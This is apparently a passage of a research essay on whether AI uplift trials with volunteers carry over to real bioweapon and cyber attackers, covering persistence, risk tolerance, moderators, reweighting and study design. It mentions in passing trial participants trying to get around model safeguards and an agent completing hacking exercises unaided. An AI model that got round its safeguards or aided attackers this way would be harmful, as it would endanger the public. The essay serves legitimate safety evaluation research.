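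Neither man is typical, and both are notorious partly because they didn't give up. Righetti tried to estimate how long lone plotters would keep working on a biological weapon, using past cases, a survey of specialists and experienced forecasters, and data on how terrorists prepare. The overall estimates in the table cover only people who have already put in a month of effort.

| Continue for at least | Past cases | Survey | Righetti's overall estimate | Plausible range |
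|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46–58% | 35% | 32% | 20–60% |
| 6 months | 37–64% | 15% | 16% | 7–40% |
| 12 months | 5–45% | 5% | 8% | 2–30% |
| 24 months | 5–25% | 1% | 4% | 1–20% |

The past cases probably make plotters look more persistent than they usually are, since people who give up early seldom appear in the record. Many of these cases also involved bombs, and Righetti suggests that people might give up sooner on an epidemic weapon because it is difficult to create, especially when easier weapons are available. As a rough check, Righetti looked at how long people stick to diets, gym memberships and New Year's resolutions, while accepting that these are very different from plotting an attack.

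Righetti's overall estimate is that about half the remaining plotters drop out each time the time elapsed doubles, so the share left after *t* months is roughly 1/*t*. Half would stop within two months, but if nobody continued beyond two years, the 8 per cent who lasted at least a year would do about 40 per cent of all the work. An eight-week trial is therefore a reasonable match for the typical lone plotter but a poor one for this small minority.

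Plotters don't always choose when to stop. Informers, for example, ended the R.I.S.E. plot within months. An article in Small Wars Journal argues that the break-up of terrorist networks has forced attackers to act quickly to avoid detection, which limits them to weapons that ordinary violent criminals can get. Eight weeks in an equipped laboratory could be more time than such attackers would ever have.

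### What repeated attempts do to uplift

Hong's participants could attempt each task as often as they liked, so the trial's completion rates and its estimated ratio of 1.42 for a typical task cover every attempt over the eight weeks.

An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose AI raises the chance of success on one attempt from 5 to 7 per cent, a ratio of 1.4. If each attempt has the same chance of success, *p*, and doesn't depend on earlier ones, the chance of succeeding at least once in *n* attempts is

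1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Now suppose that an attacker can keep trying indefinitely, but each failure has a chance *c* of ending the effort, through arrest, injury or loss of heart. The chance of eventual success is then

*p* ÷ [*p* + (1 − *p*)*c*].

The table applies both formulas, with the gaps and ratios calculated before rounding.

| Situation | Success without AI | Success with AI | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
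| 1 attempt | 5% | 7% | 2 points | 1.40 |
| 5 attempts | 23% | 30% | 8 points | 1.35 |
| 20 attempts | 64% | 77% | 12 points | 1.19 |
| 50 attempts | 92% | 97% | 5 points | 1.05 |
| No limit, each failure has a 5% chance of ending the effort | 51% | 60% | 9 points | 1.17 |
| No limit, each failure has a 50% chance of ending the effort | 10% | 13% | 4 points | 1.37 |

The ratio falls with more attempts, because people without AI eventually succeed too and nobody's success rate can exceed 100 per cent. The gap grows, peaks at about 13 points after 16 attempts, and then shrinks. A trial that allowed one attempt would greatly underestimate the success rate of someone who made 20, and would also overestimate the ratio and underestimate the gap. For people who give up easily, as in the last row, the single-attempt ratio is nearly right.

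Real plotters would be a mixture of these types. If they made one attempt a month and dropped out at the rate Righetti estimates, with nobody continuing beyond two years, about 15 per cent would succeed without AI and 20 per cent with it. The ratio would be 1.3, slightly below the 1.4 for a single attempt.

These calculations assume that AI changes only the chance of success on each attempt, but it could also change the chance that a failure ends the effort. In the row where that chance is 5 per cent, 60 per cent of attackers with AI eventually succeed. If AI also helped them recover from failures and cut the chance of a failure ending the effort to 3 per cent, about 72 per cent would succeed. But if using AI exposed them to a developer's monitoring and raised that chance to 8 per cent, only 48 per cent would succeed, fewer than without AI. Volunteers have no reason to fear monitoring, so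 a trial can't measure this effect.

### People learn, or repeat their mistakes

Attempts are rarely independent of one another. In *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2019) studied repeated attempts by grant-seeking scientists, entrepreneurs and 3,178 terrorist organisations. For the terrorist organisations, they used records of about 170,000 attacks between 1970 and 2017 and counted an attack as a success if it killed at least one person.

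In all three fields, the last failure before a success was better than the first, which suggests that people learn, since luck alone should produce no improvement. For terrorist groups, a "better" failure was an attack that wounded more people. But long runs of failure, which steady learning should make rare, were more common than either luck or learning alone would predict.

Yin and colleagues explain this with a model in which each attempt has many parts. For each part, people either reuse the best version from their recent attempts or make a new one, and they are less likely to replace a version that already works well. The model's main setting is how many past attempts people draw on. If that number is below a critical value, they lose good versions as fast as they find them, so their results stagnate. People who draw on more attempts than that keep what works, improve, and try again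 more quickly.

Groups that eventually killed someone had made about as many failed attempts as groups that never did, so persistence alone didn't distinguish the two. Unlike the others, the groups that eventually succeeded shortened the time between attempts, and this difference was already visible by the second failure.

This evidence concerns organisations, and very few of the attacks can have involved chemical or biological weapons. Some groups also bomb property without meaning to kill, and the study would count those attacks as failures. Even so, the evidence is a good reason to doubt forecasts that scale up the result of one attempt by simple multiplication.

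Differences between people matter as much as learning. In each row of the next table, AI raises the average success rate on the first attempt from 5 to 7 per cent, so a trial with one attempt would give the same result for every row, but after 20 attempts the results are very different.

| Assumption | 20 attempts without AI | 20 attempts with AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has the same chance | 64% | 77% | 12 points |
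| Half always fail, with or without AI; AI raises the others' chance from 10% to 14% | 44% | 48% | 4 points |
| Half always fail without AI, but AI gives them a 4% chance; the others stay at 10% | 44% | 72% | 28 points |

AI adds little in the second row because many people repeat a mistake that it doesn't correct, and a great deal in the third because it does correct it. There is some evidence that Hong's trial resembled the second row, since Rodriguez and colleagues found that many people in the AI group were still using the wrong materials in their last attempt. Newer models that avoid such mistakes could move results towards the third row.

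The trials also contain some direct evidence about time. Zhang and colleagues recorded participants' best answers at regular intervals. On most sets of problems, people with AI kept improving while the scores of people without it hardly changed, so uplift grew during the session, whether measured as a difference or a ratio. In Hong's cell-culture task, the AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average (*p* = 0.02) and needed fewer attempts. If AI mainly saves time on such a task, its effect on the success rate would shrink once everyone had enough time to finish, but an attacker in a hurry would still benefit.

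AI might also affect how long people persevere, but the evidence is contradictory. Zhang and colleagues found that people with AI expressed more confidence in their written responses, and more frustration. In Hong's trial, both groups reported similar effort and frustration, and the AI users became less convinced between the second and eighth weeks that the models were helping them. Hong's participants earned an hourly wage for attending, so their attendance is weak evidence of whether AI would keep an unpaid attacker going.

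### Large penalties and likely penalties

Attackers may persist partly because they fear punishment less. Block and Gerety (1995), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Differences between Student and Prisoner Reactions*, compared how students and prisoners responded to monetary penalties in laboratory experiments. The prisoners responded much more to the certainty of a penalty than to its size, while the students responded more to its size.

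This difference reflects attitudes to risk. A 10 per cent chance of a 100-dollar fine and a 20 per cent chance of a 50-dollar fine both cost ten dollars on average. A cautious person worries more about the 100-dollar fine, while someone who likes to gamble prefers it because it is less likely to be imposed. Block and Gerety's students behaved like the cautious person and their prisoners like the gambler. The prisoners were no worse than the students at working out what would pay, so poor arithmetic doesn't explain the result.

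*Deterrence Works for Criminals* (2014) is more encouraging about student samples. In Menusch Khadjavi's experiment, 90 women in a German prison and 92 female students could take up to ten tokens, worth two euros in total, from another player. Some faced a 50 per cent chance of a fine if they took anything.

| Group | Average taken, no penalty | Average taken, possible fine | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
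| Students | 6.5 tokens | 3.7 tokens | 44% |
| Prisoners | 4.3 tokens | 3.1 tokens | 29% |

Khadjavi considers the result reassuring for researchers who use students to study crime. Testing only students would have shown the right direction of the effect, but it might have led a researcher to expect too large a reduction among prisoners. The difference between the two reductions could be due to chance, though, and the prisoners' result was borderline (*p* = 0.064 in a two-sided test). An uplift trial could likewise show correctly that AI helps but give a wrong estimate of how much it would help attackers.

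A much larger study links risk tolerance to real crimes. Epper, Fehr and colleagues, in *Preferences predict who commits crime among young men* (2022), gave 2,254 Danish men aged 18 or 19 a series of choices between safe money and gambles, and looked up their criminal records. The share with a conviction rose from 8 per cent among the most cautious to 18 per cent among the most risk-tolerant. Most of the difference remained after the researchers allowed for school grades, self-control and family background. Men with convictions were less likely to complete the experiment. They made up 13 per cent of those who completed it, compared with 19 per cent of all those invited.

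Even among the most risk-tolerant men, 82 per cent had no criminal conviction. Risk tolerance predicted property crime but not violent, drug or sexual offences, which poor self-control predicted better. Risk-tolerant volunteers are therefore only slightly more like thieves than other volunteers are, and perhaps no more like violent offenders.

### Impatience

Ordinary offenders tend to be impatient, which should make them worse than students at long projects. Researchers usually measure impatience by offering a choice between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. *Value preference in forensic population* (Sebalo, Darashkevich and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 studies of people with criminal convictions, nine of which compared them with people who had none. In seven of the nine, the offenders were clearly more impatient. In one study, non-offenders on average valued 1,000 dollars now as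 much as 2,520 dollars in a year, while offenders valued it as much as 8,183 dollars in a year.

People who commit crimes may already be impatient before they offend. *Time discounting and criminal behavior* followed Swedish children for over 18 years and found that those who were more impatient at 13 had a significantly higher risk of later offending. This link was about a third as strong as the one between intelligence and crime.

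Impatient people also give less weight to long prison sentences. Mastrobuoni and Rivers, in *Criminal Discount Factors and Deterrence*, used a mass pardon in Italy to estimate how much offenders care about the future. They found an average annual discount factor of 0.74, which means a penalty one year away counts for 74 per cent as much as the same penalty today. At that rate, a penalty five years away counts for 22 per cent as much (0.74⁵). The sums in the earlier comparison imply a factor of 0.12 for offenders and 0.40 for everyone else, so estimates of impatience depend on how researchers measure it.

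These findings may not apply to people who plan mass violence, because someone who is impatient about money can still be very patient about revenge. Sebalo and colleagues found only a tenuous link between impatience and violent crime. They also cite research in which Americans with aggressive or sadistic traits were more willing than others to pass up a chance to do minor harm now in order to do greater harm later.

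A long project also filters out impatient people. Most ordinary offenders would probably give up before many students did, but the few attackers still working after a year must be unusually patient. A student sample could therefore overestimate how persistent attackers are in general while underestimating the persistence of those who get furthest.

### Accepting danger is different from accepting failure

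A suicide bomber accepts certain death but usually relies on a well-tested weapon. Such a person tolerates extreme personal danger but may tolerate very little risk of failure. Researchers who describe attackers simply as risk-takers miss this difference.

The terrorism specialist Bruce Hoffman argued in *New and Continuing Forms of Terrorism* (2000) that even fanatical groups are cautious about their methods. He called them "operationally conservative" because they keep to a narrow set of tactics that they have mastered and expect to succeed. He also described two older explanations for why terrorists avoided chemical, biological and nuclear weapons: they were wary of methods they had not mastered, and they were afraid of harming themselves with substances they didn't understand.

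A group can also avoid danger without any of its members being afraid. Koehler-Derrick and Milton (2017), in *Choose Your Weapon*, studied more than 350 terrorist organisations and argued that groups with few recruits are less likely to use guns, because a gun exposes the person firing it and these groups can't easily replace the members they lose. Militias and groups with goals beyond one country didn't fit the pattern. The study compared guns with bombs, which are both familiar, so it doesn't test whether groups avoid unfamiliar weapons.

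Other specialists put more weight on novelty. *Terrorist Innovations in Weapons of Mass Effect*, the report of a 2010 workshop, calls innovation "a constant feature of terrorism" and includes studies of the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the London bombings of 2005. The disagreement is smaller than it looks because, according to The National Interest's *Low-Tech Terrorism*, terrorists mostly innovate by adapting tactics they already use, as the hijackers of 2001 did. Innovators like Aum Shinrikyo, which kept working on biological weapons through years of failure, are much rarer.

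Trials don't reproduce attackers' tolerance for danger or failure well. Safety rules stop volunteers from taking dangerous shortcuts that might speed up an attacker's work or end it in an accident. But volunteers lose almost nothing if they fail, so they will keep working on an unfamiliar task that a cautious group of attackers would never have started.

How much AI could change terrorists' behaviour depends on why they are cautious. If groups avoid unfamiliar weapons mainly because the work is too hard, more of them could try if a model made it easier. If they mainly want reliability, a modest uplift may change nothing. A group with a conventional plan that works 60 per cent of the time has little reason to switch to a weapon whose chance of success AI has raised from 5 to 7 per cent, even though that would count as a 1.4-fold uplift in a trial.

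## When does a result from volunteers carry over to attackers?

The average uplift in a trial carries over to attackers if AI helps everyone by the same amount, or if the traits that change its effect, called moderators, are equally common among volunteers and attackers. Training, patience and the need for secrecy could all be moderators. Differences in other traits don't distort the uplift estimate, although they may still make the success rate wrong.

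### The size of the error

Suppose AI raises the success rate of untrained people by 4 percentage points and that of trained people by 12. In a trial, 80 per cent of the volunteers are untrained and 20 per cent are trained. Among the attackers of interest, 40 per cent are untrained and 60 per cent are trained. The average uplifts are:

- Volunteers: 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 12 = 5.6 points
- Attackers: 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 12 = 8.8 points

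The trial underestimates the attackers' uplift by 3.2 points even if the researchers made no mistakes. For any number of groups, the error is

Σ (*s*ₖ − *t*ₖ) × *u*ₖ,

where *s*ₖ is group *k*'s share of the sample, *t*ₖ is its share of the target population, *u*ₖ is its uplift, and Σ means adding up the results for all groups. In the example, this is (0.8 − 0.4) × 4 + (0.2 − 0.6) × 12 = −3.2.

With two groups, the error is the difference in shares multiplied by the difference in uplifts, here 0.4 × (4 − 12). Even a very unrepresentative sample therefore gives a small error if AI helps both groups about equally. With more groups, errors can also cancel out.

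Adding success rates to the example shows that a trial can be wrong about several quantities at once, and in different directions.

| People | Success without AI | Success with AI | Uplift as a difference | Uplift as a ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 5% | 9% | 4 points | 1.80 |
| Trained | 30% | 42% | 12 points | 1.40 |
| Volunteers (80% untrained) | 10% | 15.6% | 5.6 points | 1.56 |
| Attackers (40% untrained) | 20% | 28.8% | 8.8 points | 1.44 |

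The volunteers' success rate with AI underestimates the attackers' rate by 13.2 percentage points. The volunteers' uplift underestimates the attackers' uplift in percentage points but overestimates it as a ratio. The ratio for a mixed population has to be calculated from its average success rates with and without AI. Averaging the ratios of 1.80 and 1.40, weighted by each group's share of the volunteers, would incorrectly give 1.72.

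### Reweighting

Researchers who have measured a moderator can correct for it by estimating the uplift in each subgroup of the trial and averaging the results, weighting each subgroup by its share of attackers instead of its share of volunteers. In the example, each trained volunteer would get a weight of 3 (0.6 ÷ 0.2) and each untrained volunteer a weight of 0.5 (0.4 ÷ 0.8), which would raise the estimate from 5.6 to the correct 8.8.

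*External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2015) gives a general theory of when such a correction is possible. It covers the transfer of a causal effect from an experiment to a new population that researchers can observe but not experiment on. Attackers are an example, since researchers can read court records and developers' reports about them but can't put them in a trial. Researchers first draw a diagram of what they know about how the two populations differ. They then use formal rules to determine, before looking at the data, whether the transfer is possible and which measurements it would need from each population.

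Those measurements are hard to get for attackers. Researchers would need to know what share of attackers are trained, which Binder's database usually doesn't record. They would also have to assume that trained attackers gain as much from AI as trained volunteers do. If that assumption is wrong, correcting the mix of people would leave part of the error in place.

Reweighting also makes an estimate less precise. Suppose the trial in the example had 150 participants, half with AI and half without. Only 30 would be trained, 15 in each condition. Reweighting would widen the 95 per cent margin of error from about 10 points either way to about 21, because the estimate would depend heavily on those 30 people.

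Reweighting also cannot bring an old result up to date, so even a perfectly reweighted trial from 2025 would still describe the models and users of 2025. Paskov and colleagues list two further threats to external validity: people's skill with AI changes along with the technology, and so does what they can do without AI.

### Traits that no volunteer has

Researchers can adjust for a shortage of trained volunteers by counting each one, say, three times, but they cannot reweight for intent. A group's weight is its share of the target population divided by its share of the sample. All attackers intend harm and, as far as anyone knows, no volunteers do, so the weight for people who intend harm would be 100 per cent divided by zero, which is undefined.

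The same problem arises with conditions that are the same for everyone in a trial. If nobody in either group had to hide their work or fear arrest, researchers can't tell from the data how secrecy or fear changes uplift.

Volunteers don't vary in malicious intent, but researchers could assume that intent matters only through things that do vary among them, such as how many hours they work. They could then compare the uplift of people who worked long and short hours. But people who choose to work longer may differ in other ways, and nobody could check that intent has no other effect. The assumption is easier to defend for a purely technical task than for a whole attack.

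### Giving a range instead

When researchers can't calculate the attackers' uplift, they can still give a range and state its assumptions. The simplest range requires no information about the attackers' training. In the example, any mixture of untrained and trained people must have an average uplift between 4 and 12 points. The direction of an effect is easier to carry over than its size, because if AI helps every subgroup, it also helps the attackers on average whatever their mix, provided that attackers respond as volunteers with the same training do.

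Information about attackers can narrow this range slightly. In Binder's database, the share of named people with some university education could be anywhere from 19 to 92 per cent. If university education counted as training, the average uplift would be between 5.5 and 11.4 points.

Specialists have to judge how much malicious intent changes uplift. They might think, for example, that attackers get anywhere from half to twice as much uplift as volunteers with the same training.

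| Assumption | Attackers' uplift |
|---|---|
| Attackers have the same mix of training as the volunteers | 5.6 points |
| Attackers could have any mix of training | 4 to 12 points |
| Between 19% and 92% of attackers are trained | 5.5 to 11.4 points |
| As above, and intent may halve or double the uplift | 2.8 to 22.7 points |

Uncertainty from the trial's sample size would widen each of these ranges. Even a wide range can be enough for a decision, though. If a developer had decided to add safeguards at an uplift of 25 points, every value in the last row would fall below that threshold. At a threshold of 10 points, the trial wouldn't be enough to decide.

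It may be easier to work backwards from the threshold. If the estimated uplift is 5.6 points, the true uplift would have to be about 4.5 times the estimate to reach the threshold of 25. Specialists may be able to judge whether a factor of 4.5 is plausible even if they can't estimate how much intent changes uplift.

### The defence of student samples

Researchers in other fields have argued about student participants for decades. In an influential 1986 article, the psychologist David Sears criticised social psychology for relying on college students, whom he called a "narrow data base". In *Students as Experimental Participants*, Druckman and Kam (2009) reply that students are not inherently a problem and that critics should have to show why they are.

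Druckman and Kam support this with a simulation in which a persuasive message shifts opinion by 5 units among people with unsettled views and not at all among people with firm ones. They simulate experiments with 200 people from three populations, running each experiment 1,000 times.

| Simulated sample | Firmness of views | Average effect found |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 90% unsettled, 10% firm | 4.5 |
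| Random sample of the public | Mostly in between | 2.5 |
| Delegates at a party convention | 10% unsettled, 90% firm | 0.5 |

The students' result is badly wrong for convention delegates, as the error formula predicts. But when Druckman and Kam also estimated how the effect changed with the firmness of people's views, all three samples gave the right answer on average, even the student sample, in which only 20 of 200 people had firm views. Druckman and Kam conclude that a student sample is misleading under this approach only if it has virtually no variation in the trait that matters.

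A critic of an uplift trial should name a moderator, meaning a trait that changes the size of the effect, not just point out that volunteers are younger than plotters. Druckman and Kam describe a study in which Kam compared students with a national sample on two likely moderators of how people respond to political information: political awareness and enjoyment of thinking. The students scored 0.34 on awareness and the public 0.27, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the scores for enjoyment of thinking were 0.64 and 0.60.

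However, Druckman and Kam's exception for traits that don't vary within a sample applies to malicious intent, which doesn't vary among volunteers. Their argument supports using student samples to study the effects of education or reasoning ability, but not the effects of malice.

Their view of the burden of proof is also less convincing when the subject is weapons because, as OpenAI points out, missing a real danger could do far more harm than a false alarm. If a trial finds little uplift, those who rely on that finding should have to explain why it would hold for attackers.

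### Evidence from surveys and games

Whether treatment effects vary between people is partly an empirical question. *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples* (Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix, 2018) covers 27 survey experiments, each run once on a nationally representative American sample and once on paid workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk website. Most tested how information or an argument affected people's attitudes. The analyses used 69,599 observations. The paper gives a total of 101,745 survey responses, but that counts some survey waves more than once, according to its *Errata*. The correction doesn't change the conclusions.

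Coppock and colleagues divided participants by age, education, gender, race, ideology and party, and compared the effect in each subgroup across the two samples. The effects differed significantly in 59 of 393 comparisons, or 15 per cent, which is more than the 5 per cent that chance alone would produce. But the two samples never showed significant effects in opposite directions.

The samples might have agreed because the effects hardly varied from person to person, or because they varied in ways unrelated to who joined Mechanical Turk. To find out which, Coppock and colleagues looked within each experiment and found that most subgroups responded much like the average participant. They conclude that the effects were mostly uniform. If uplift were similarly uniform, using unrepresentative volunteers would matter very little.

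*Treatment interactions can be hard to estimate from data* (2019), a post on a statistics blog, disputes the idea that treatment effects rarely vary, arguing that they all do and that the useful question is by how much. Coppock and colleagues accept that their categories were crude and their subgroups fairly small. They expect that larger samples would reveal differences, but argue that differences so hard to detect can't be large.

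That argument works better for opinions than for skilled work. Almost anyone can read a short message and be somewhat persuaded by it. To benefit from advice about a laboratory procedure or a computer attack, a person has to ask a suitable question, recognise a bad answer and follow a good one. People differ greatly in these abilities, so uplift probably varies more from person to person than the effects in these surveys do. Coppock and colleagues also kept the task and setting the same in each pair of experiments, whereas attackers have different tasks and settings from volunteers.

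The economists Snowberg and Yariv made a similar comparison between students and other groups in *Testing the Waters* (2021), using games and choices about money. They surveyed about 90 per cent of the roughly 900 undergraduates at the California Institute of Technology, a couple of hundred students in British Columbia, 1,000 people chosen to resemble the American public, and workers on Mechanical Turk, according to *Beyond the lab* (American Economic Association (AEA), 2021). They measured attitudes to risk, lying, altruism and competition, among other things.

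The students came closer to the economist's ideal of a rational decision-maker, and the other samples gave noisier answers. But the relationships between behaviours were similar in every group. Snowberg and Yariv conclude that students' behaviour can set bounds on other people's. Students discount the future less than other people do, and Snowberg explained in an interview with the AEA that this matters if a policy depends on the exact rate, but not if it only requires that people discount the future at all.

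Students' success rates might set bounds on those of attackers. If students are better than most untrained people at following technical material, their success rate is a plausible upper bound for untrained attackers under the same conditions. For a team with a specialist, it would be closer to a lower bound. Researchers can't bound uplift this way unless they know whether it rises or falls with ability.

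None of these studies included people selected for wanting to commit serious violence, and Snowberg and Yariv measured behaviours and the links between them, not the effect of giving people a tool. These studies and the survey experiments are evidence against assuming that results from students are always misleading, but they provide very little evidence that students' uplift matches attackers'.

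Druckman and Kam also warn that the setting can matter more than the sample. They cite research in which political messages had a much smaller effect once people could choose whether to receive them. Uplift trials give people access to AI and often train them to use it, but an attacker might not trust a model, or might avoid it for fear of being reported. OpenAI let participants in its AI group ignore the model, and some did. The company considers this realistic because malicious actors might also wrongly dismiss AI as unhelpful.

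### Do novices or experts gain more?

Uplift studies differ on whether AI helps trained people more than untrained people. Experts gained more than students in OpenAI's 2024 trial, while novices gained more than technical participants in the hacking trial by Aguirre and colleagues. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes a hacking competition in which experienced teams gained most.

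| Study | Less trained participants | More trained participants | Main complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Accuracy rose by 0.25 on a ten-point scale | Accuracy rose by 0.88 | Experts had a model that didn't refuse requests |
| Aguirre and colleagues | Completion rose by 18 percentage points | Completion rose by 5 percentage points | Easiest attack only, and generally not significant |
| IT Brief New Zealand | Weaker results with AI | Sizeable productivity gains with AI | Probably no random assignment |

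OpenAI's experts also improved more in completeness, by 0.82 points compared with 0.41 for the students. But one automatic search found refusals in about 10 per cent of the students' conversations and 1 per cent of the experts', and some students spent a lot of time trying to get around the safeguards. OpenAI declines to draw strong conclusions from comparing the two groups, partly because the students were older and better educated than it had intended, with a median age of 25. About half the students but very few of the experts used language models every day, which could have made the experts' advantage look smaller than it was. OpenAI found no effect of previous use on accuracy, but its groups were too small to rule one out.

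In the trial by Aguirre and colleagues, novices who completed a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical participants who completed one were 1.4 times as fast. These figures exclude everyone who failed, so they compare different kinds of people in each condition. They were also not statistically significant. Aguirre and colleagues see possible signs of "skill-levelling", in which AI narrows the gap between beginners and experienced people.

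If the estimates for the easiest attack were exactly right, the average uplift would depend heavily on the share of novices among attackers. It would be 15.4 points if 80 per cent were novices (0.8 × 18 + 0.2 × 5) and 7.6 if 20 per cent were. Most of the attackers whom developers have publicly described had relevant experience, which would favour the lower figure. But experienced attackers might gain more on a harder exercise.

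Hack The Box, which sells cybersecurity training, compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not in a three-day competition with 36 challenges. The unequal numbers suggest that teams weren't randomly assigned, so those using AI may have differed from the others in skill or motivation. The comparison is weaker evidence than a randomized trial, but teams using agents are closer to how many real attackers now work than an individual with a chatbot.

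These results could all be correct if uplift doesn't rise or fall steadily with training. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university training may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Specialists already have the basic knowledge, so they mainly gain speed and help with problems. If so, people with intermediate training would gain the most, and a trial that recruited only beginners and experts would miss this. Task difficulty should also matter, because an expert has little room to improve on an easy task and a novice may fail a hard one no matter how good the advice is.

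### What the laboratory trial could have detected

Hong and colleagues found no moderators in their laboratory trial, but they tested for them only in the cell-culture task because too few people completed the harder tasks.

| Possible moderator | *p*-value for a change in AI's effect |
|---|---|
| Nonverbal reasoning | 0.90 |
| Previous biology experience | 0.27 |
| Previous experience with language models | 0.12 |
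| Number of YouTube searches | 0.38 |

These tests could have detected only very large differences. When researchers split a trial into two equal subgroups, the difference between the subgroups' uplifts is about twice as uncertain as the overall uplift. They therefore need four times as many people to detect a difference as large as the overall uplift, and 16 times as many to detect a difference half that size. A trial with 153 people would have needed about 600 participants for the larger difference and 2,400 for the smaller.

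If Hong and colleagues had split their participants into two equal halves, the difference in uplift between them would have had to be about 30 percentage points to be statistically significant, by a rough calculation from the cell-culture results. If AI had helped one half by 5 points and the other by 22, the trial would usually have missed the difference.

Even an overall effect was hard to detect on the core sequence of tasks. Hong and colleagues calculate that if the true effect had been to triple the odds of success, they would have had a 73 per cent chance of detecting it.

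The participants also varied too little in biology experience to test its effect well. On a 30-point scale, 84 per cent scored 10 or less, and the entry rules excluded anyone with much hands-on practice. Druckman and Kam say a convenience sample fails in a situation close to this one. The trial may offer some evidence on whether a little experience changes uplift among novices, but it offers almost none about people like Aum Shinrikyo's chemist or al-Qaeda's microbiologist.

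Uplift may have differed between participants even when a trial reports "no moderators found." Reporting the uplift in each subgroup with its margin of error, even a wide one, would be more useful for decisions about safeguards, because readers could see which differences the trial had ruled out.

### When an agent does the work

AI agents could make the user's skill much less important. Claude Code, the agent that Sperisen and colleagues tested, solved the earlier RAND trial's hacking exercises without skilled guidance. Inexperienced attackers have long relied on tools written by more skilled people, and Sperisen and colleagues point out that an agent can now write such tools on demand. They think it is reasonable to assume that untrained people can already break into many systems that lack the latest security fixes, or will be able to very soon. Some people still have trouble installing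 the agent, but a chatbot can help them.

This changes which results carry over. Suppose an agent succeeds in 90 per cent of attempts, whoever starts it.

| User | Success without AI | Success with an agent | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained person | 2% | 90% | 88 points |
| Technical person | 20% | 90% | 70 points |
| Professional hacker | 85% | 90% | 5 points |

Unlike in the earlier example of students and professionals, volunteers' success rate with AI would now be an excellent guide to attackers', but their uplift could still be very misleading. Everyone would succeed at the same rate with the agent, so uplift would depend entirely on what each person could have done without it.

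Sperisen and colleagues ran no new control group, but the earlier trial can serve as a rough one. Almost nobody in it completed the harder attacks, so for people like those participants, the uplift from an agent on these exercises would be nearly as large as the agent's own success rate.

As attacks require less skill, the number that succeed depends more on how many people decide to try. If a million people could install such an agent and one in 100,000 of them attempted an attack, a 90 per cent success rate would produce nine successful attacks from ten attempts. A perfect agent would add only one more. If easier attacks tempted five times as many people to try, there would be 45 successes with no improvement in the agent. No uplift trial measures that increase in attempts. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that developers concentrate on not enabling new would-be attackers, and that companies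 prepare for attackers who persist longer with AI's help.

It is too early to conclude that skill no longer matters in computer attacks generally. A skilled user might know when an agent is about to attract attention, or what to do when it gets stuck. The exercises had no active defenders, and Sperisen and colleagues argue that future tests need people who can notice an attack and respond. They add that AI may strengthen defenders too. Tests with defenders would cost more, and their results would depend partly on how good the defenders were.

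In biology, people still have to do most of the physical work, so their training and manual skill should continue to affect the results. Automation could change this. Chan and colleagues describe a system of AI agents and a two-armed robot that grew cells about as successfully as people do by hand. But few attackers are likely to have such equipment, so a volunteer's own abilities still matter more in a laboratory trial than in one where an agent does the hacking.

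## Can a study be designed to come closer to real attackers?

Researchers can bring a study closer to real attackers in skill, resources, teamwork and time, but not in intent or fear of arrest. These changes also draw on the same limited budget, so a study that uses teams or runs longer usually produces fewer independent results and measures uplift less precisely. For some questions, researchers can avoid much of the problem by testing a barrier, such as a licensing office, instead of the people who try to get past it.

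| Change | What it can fix | Main cost | What it leaves unfixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the target actor in advance | Vague conclusions about "malicious actors" | The result covers fewer attackers | Participants are still volunteers |
| Recruit at several skill levels | Ignorance of how uplift varies with training | Many more participants | Intent, secrecy |
| Use teams | No division of labour | Fewer independent results | Loyalty, fear of informers |
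| Allow more time | Efforts cut short | Wages; models go out of date | Whether anyone would persist unpaid |
| Pay for success | Weak effort | Bonuses; temptation to cheat | Conviction, fear |
| Employ professional security testers | No experience of attacking | High fees | Testers have permission to attack |

### Matching the sample to a named attacker

Naming the target actor takes almost no effort and helps researchers work out what to give participants. Gupta and colleagues were unusually specific. In three of their scenarios, the attacker was a lone "incel", a member of an online subculture of men who resent their lack of sexual relationships, with 7,500 dollars to spend. The researchers thought the incel's ideology did not fit the pursuit of nuclear weapons, so the attacker in the nuclear scenario was a smuggler with apocalyptic beliefs and 75,000 dollars.

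They then lost some of this precision by judging the plans against all past plots. Of 89 biological plots in the database, 23 led to the use of an agent, so they set 26 per cent as the threshold for a reliable plan. Technical experts gave plans written with the model an average 7 per cent chance of delivering the weapon, and specialists in terrorism and security gave them 25 per cent. But the 89 plots cover every kind of non-state actor, and none caused 100 casualties, the minimum in the scenario. This makes 26 per cent a doubtful benchmark for a lone man with a small budget and a very ambitious aim.

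The task matters as much as the profile. Romero-Severson and colleagues want a task that almost nobody in the control group can finish, since otherwise AI has little room to help. They suggest making a harmless procedure harder with a time limit, missing supplies or mislabelled samples. But researchers may choose obstacles that AI happens to be good at overcoming, and the measured uplift would then depend more on their choices than on anything an attacker would face.

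Recruiting at several skill levels is the best way to find out whether training changes uplift. Researchers should measure skill instead of relying on job titles. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* used a test to determine who could take part and in which division. Researchers should then randomly assign people to AI or no AI within each level. Estimates for each level will be less precise than the estimate for the whole sample. With 150 participants and success rates near 50 per cent, the margin of error on the uplift is about 16 percentage points either way for the whole sample, and about 28 points within each of three equal skill levels.

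### Teams, time and money

Putting 150 people into teams of three makes a study's estimates less precise, because it provides 50 results instead of 150. Teams are still worth using when the study is meant to represent an organised group, because members can fill gaps in each other's knowledge. However, a team of strangers will not reproduce the trust within a cult or its fear of informers.

Dividing the task into stages is a cheaper substitute. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend letting participants attempt every stage even if they failed the one before. Chan and colleagues want researchers to measure finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure separately. They could then estimate what a group would achieve if it gave each stage to its most suitable member, although they would have to assume that work passes smoothly from one person to the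 next.

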